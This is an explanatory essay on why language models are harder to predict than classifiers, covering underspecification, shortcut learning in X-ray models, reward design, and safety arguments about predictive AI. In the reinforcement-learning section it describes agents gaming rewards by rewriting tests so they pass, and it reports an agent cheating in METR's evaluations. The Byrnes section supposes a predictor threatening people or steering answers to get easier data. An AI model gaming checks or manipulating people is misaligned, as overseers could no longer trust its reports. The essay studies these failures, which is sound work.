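A general-purpose language model is harder to predict than a classifier, mostly because it writes free text and people use it for almost anything. The absence of labels is only an indirect cause. Reinforcement learning constrains a model's behaviour less than self-supervised learning does, even on the training tasks.

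### What a classifier's test error describes

Suppose the hospital trains a classifier on X-rays with diagnoses and tests it on 2,000 other films. The classifier has two possible outputs, and both its loss and its test measure what the hospital wants, which is correct diagnoses. If it gets 10% of the test films wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2000}} = 0.013$$

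so its error rate on similar films is probably between 8.7% and 11.3%. The hospital also knows everything that can go wrong with a single film: the classifier can miss a pneumonia or report one that isn't there.

A developer can measure a language model's loss on new web pages at least as precisely, but nobody uses the model to predict web pages. The model also has too many possible outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token replies has 531 digits.

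This advantage of classifiers is the best argument that self-supervised models are less predictable. However, the guarantee covers only similar films, taken with the same equipment from the same kinds of patients.

### Equally accurate classifiers that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They tested whether such models also behave alike on other data.

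Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns. One is $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and the other is $D$, the number of days for which someone stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the first weeks of data reveal only that difference. With $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, the rate is 0.3 per day. With $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$, it is also 0.3. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

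$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}, \qquad R = \beta D$$

which gives about 3% for the first pair and 58% for the second. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data, the starting value of $D$ determined which forecast they got.

They found similar effects in neural networks when they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet's labels, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so one run could easily score 17% and another 22%. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

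The effect was sometimes small. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy fell to 25.9%, but the standard deviation across runs was only 0.2 points. A developer who had tested one run could have roughly predicted the others' scores, although two runs disagreed on about half the images.

Even linear models showed the problem. The team built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from genetic variants that usually occur together. The models did about equally well on people from the mainly British population used for training. Their ranking in that group correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking among non-British people.

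D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the training data. Their example of a data fault is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so the most accurate classifier would use it, and a second training run would probably have the same fault. When training is underspecified, some runs may produce a model without the fault, but ordinary test accuracy doesn't show which ones.

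### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Relying on the ink is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Chest X-rays contain many such features.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes networks that identified with 100% accuracy whether a hospital's portable X-rays came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was significantly more common in one group. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

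A network can do quite well with this information alone. Suppose half the films come from the wards, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, and half from the emergency department, where 5% do. A network that used nothing about the lungs and gave every ward patient a higher risk score than every emergency patient would rank a random pneumonia patient above a random healthy one about 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the hospital then bought new scanners for the wards, the network's ranking could immediately become no better than chance.

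The networks could identify the department, but that doesn't prove that a pneumonia detector would use this information. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) provide more direct evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They found that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding features instead of signs of the disease. The systems seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that passing a test on outside data doesn't rule out shortcuts. A second hospital might have the same quirk as the first.

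Removing visible marks from the films wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts.

Self-supervised pretraining might not help with this. A network that learns to fill in missing parts of X-rays is likely to represent the type of scanner, because the scanner affects every pixel. A small classifier on top could then use that information. But the labels link the scanner to pneumonia, so they are part of the problem here.

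### Labels, free text and general use

Large language models usually learn without labels, write free text, and are used for many purposes. Other models have different combinations of these properties.

| Model | Human labels in training | Output | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier trained from scratch | yes | one of two diagnoses | one |
| DINOv3 with a fixed classifier on top | only for the classifier | one of a fixed list of classes | one |
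| Translation system trained only on translators' work | yes | free text | one |
| Assistant trained only on people's replies to all kinds of requests | yes | free text | many |
| Base language model | no | free text | many |

DINOv3's encoder learned without labels, but with a classifier on top it can't threaten a user or give instructions for making a weapon. An assistant trained only on human demonstrations could do both, even if people had written every target in its training data. Like a base model, it would face new requests and have to continue from text it had already generated. Most of the surprises that people associate with self-supervised learning therefore come from generating free text and being used for many different tasks.

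The absence of labels still matters because it makes general models affordable. Nobody could pay people to write trillions of tokens of demonstrations, so in practice developers can only get a capable general assistant by starting with existing text. That text also teaches the model many things no developer chose, including the voices of the characters it can play, whereas developers could at least decide what each demonstration should be like.

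Label-free pretraining can also make a model with a fixed list of outputs less predictable. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify who a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also measured how closely each model's reliance on gender followed the actual share of women in each profession. A model that has learned this stereotype is more likely to link "she" to the nurse than to the mechanic, even when the sentence makes clear who is meant. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

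The five copies also differed before any fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, which partly measures how often a model prefers stereotyped completions, spanned 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard were closer together, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

These results show that both kinds of training can be underspecified, but not which is more underspecified. None of the experiments described here compared the two directly. That would require training the same network many times with labels and many times without, fitting the same kind of classifier to each trained network, and comparing how much the results varied on unfamiliar data.

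### Rewards leave the means open

In pretraining, every position in the text has its own target. In reinforcement learning, an agent often gets a single score for a whole attempt, and training maximises the expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete attempt, including everything the agent writes and does, $P_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. Two attempts with the same reward count equally, even if their steps differ. Suppose the agent has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. It can earn that reward by fixing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

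Training can even make cheating more likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts try to fix the fault and fail, while one passes by rewriting the tests. If each attempt is weighted by its reward minus the average, as before, training pushes the agent towards the cheat with a weight of 0.875 and away from each honest attempt with a weight of 0.125. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

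Reinforcement learning constrains a model's behaviour less than pretraining does. The lowest possible loss would fix a language model's predictions throughout its training text, but two agents with the highest possible reward can behave differently on the tasks they trained on. Developers can narrow the range of behaviour by starting from a pretrained model, penalising large departures from it and checking for known cheats, though they can only check for cheats they have thought of.

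A reward makes some predictions easier. If there is an easy way to raise the reward, an agent will probably find it with enough training, so a developer can often predict what the agent will aim for, though not how it will achieve it. A base model has no comparable reward for a whole task.

METR, which tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests. Rewarding outcomes could produce this kind of behaviour, but testing a finished agent can't show which stage of training caused it. Pretraining text contains many accounts of people cheating in exams and exploiting loopholes, so a base model could already be able to cheat. Reinforcement learning may then have made cheating more common by rewarding it, and the agent's instructions and tools may have made it easier.

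To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the base model and to copies saved during post-training, and count how often each one cheated. Without that comparison, nobody can attribute the cheating to pretraining alone. Pretraining can explain why the model knew how to cheat, but a training stage that rewarded passing scores is the more obvious explanation for why it pursued them.

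### Could pure prediction be safer?

Some researchers hoped that self-supervised learning would make advanced AI safer because it involves predicting text rather than pursuing rewards. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post he described as brainstorming, Byrnes (2019) considered an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built entirely by self-supervised learning. An AGI is a system with broad abilities at or above human level.

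Byrnes argued that reinforcement learning trains a system to do things in the world, while self-supervised learning mostly produces a model of the world. Developers could then decide separately how to get answers out of that model, without having to define a reward for good answers, which is hard when nobody knows the answers. The model would also have learned how people think, so its ideas for curing a disease would tend to be ones people would want.

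He attached strict conditions. The system would only answer questions. Developers would fix the training data in advance and stop all learning before anyone asked a question. The questions would be about a world without AGI, such as how a person there might design a better solar cell, so that the system wouldn't have to consider the effects of its own answer.

Byrnes argued that gradient descent only corrects a model's predictions for data it has already seen. He was replying to the objection that a system trained to predict well might try to make the world easier to predict, for example by threatening people until they gave it files full of zeros. If the data and their order are already fixed, training does not reward a plan to obtain easier data later.

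He soon became less confident about this reply. Suppose developers ask the system to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it on articles about whatever it names. Its answer affects what it will have to predict. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, it might answer "hematite" because those articles would be easier to predict.

Whether this happens depends on how the system generates text. Suppose it gives pyrite a probability of 0.6, split equally among 1,000 possible articles, and hematite 0.4, split equally among 10. Each article about pyrite then has a probability of 0.0006, and each one about hematite has a probability of 0.04. A system that searched for the most likely article would choose hematite. One that sampled words one at a time, as language models usually do, would still produce "pyrite" 60% of the time. Byrnes accepted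 that favouring hematite would be a mistake in reasoning, but thought a system using rough rules of thumb might make it.

Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes treated this as one of many ordinary reasoning errors and expected it to fade as a system learned. He pointed out that most "predictive" training is what he called postdiction, because the system guesses something that has already happened. The next word in GPT-3's training text had usually been there for years, so the model gained nothing in training by trying to influence it.

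He did describe another way for predictions to fulfil themselves. Investors might secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices and buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a rise then usually come true and its predictions of a fall often don't, so it gradually stops predicting falls. The investors could avoid this by keeping the results of their trades out of its data, or by giving it what they had learned from its predictions, so that it could infer why the price rose.

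By then Byrnes had lost his enthusiasm for building AGI by prediction alone because he had come to think it wouldn't be capable enough, not because he thought it was especially dangerous. Solving a hard problem means trying approaches, abandoning dead ends and learning which strategies work, and he thought a system would need reinforcement learning for that. He now expected self-supervised learning to supply one part of an AGI, its model of the world, and he considered the whole system dangerous by default.

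Developers have since combined self-supervised pretraining with reinforcement learning, so his original argument barely applies to the products people use now. Agents that run code and send messages also don't meet his condition that the system only answer questions.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, revived the hope for large language models. They proposed treating these models as predictors of the world and choosing what to condition them on so that a useful output is also the likely one. They saw significant opportunities in this but also "potentially fatal safety problems". One difficulty is that a model asked for an excellent research paper from the future might predict what another AI system would write, and that text could reflect any harmful aims the system had. This is more likely now that web crawls contain so much AI-written text.

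### Christiano's case against relying on unsupervised learning

In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano argued against basing safety research on what unsupervised learning might one day provide. Many researchers hoped it would discover the same concepts people use, which would let them simply tell a machine what they wanted. Christiano thought this hope was reasonable but too vague to rely on.

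He illustrated the difference with a system that learns to recognise scenes containing people. If it trains on human labels, a more capable version should predict those labels more accurately, including the labellers' mistakes. An unsupervised system might learn which scenes "really" contain people and be right where the labellers were wrong. Or it might learn something else. Nobody knew enough about such systems to say which it would learn, and the problem is worse for a concept like "good".

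He argued that researchers should not make any strong assumption about a model's internal concepts, or about its behaviour beyond the tasks on which developers can give feedback. He used "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include supervised learning, and he thought accurate prediction was similar enough to treat in the same way. He was not claiming that label-free training is dangerous, and he even said that progress in unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic about controlling AI.

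Later developments partly support both sides. Language models understand instructions in ordinary language, as the optimists had hoped. But developers used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make them follow instructions reliably, and Christiano had expected feedback-based methods to remain useful even if unsupervised learning became dominant. The model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law also supports his caution, because it shows that a system can predict well without using the concepts people expect.

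### Predicting where a system will fail

It may be more practical for developers to accept that a system will sometimes fail, however it was trained, and try to predict when. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research on how well people can anticipate measurable results, such as whether an answer will be correct or safe, without predicting the exact output. For example, a company may want its marketing text to be surprising, as long as it can predict that the text won't be offensive.

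The paper argues that an average isn't enough for this purpose. Its example is six self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two others follow no simple pattern. A passenger can use the first car safely by avoiding winding roads, but has no such rule for the two cars without a simple pattern.

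The proposed solution is a second model that estimates, before the system starts, whether it will succeed. Suppose a car would complete 625 of 1,000 journeys, and the second model approves 600 of them, of which 588 succeed. The success rate on approved journeys is 98%, but the second model also rejects 37 journeys that would have succeeded. If the failures followed no pattern, only about 375 of the 600 approved journeys would succeed, the same 62.5% rate as without the second model.

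According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, this approach suits general-purpose systems because developers have no single task or specification to verify them against. The paper aims for a good balance between performance and predictability. It also says, less carefully, that predictability should take priority over performance. That can't be right on its own, because a car that never starts is perfectly predictable but useless.

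Later research has addressed parts of this programme. Patel and colleagues forecast how abilities develop during training, as does Howe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer to predicting individual results, because they studied misalignment question by question. None of this work estimates whether an agent will behave acceptably on a particular task that takes hundreds of steps.

A model that predicts success usually learns from past cases labelled as successes or failures, so it is a supervised classifier and has the weakness that D'Amour and colleagues found. If its training data only includes journeys in rain, fog or sunshine, its performance on those journeys is weak evidence that it will approve the right ones in snow.
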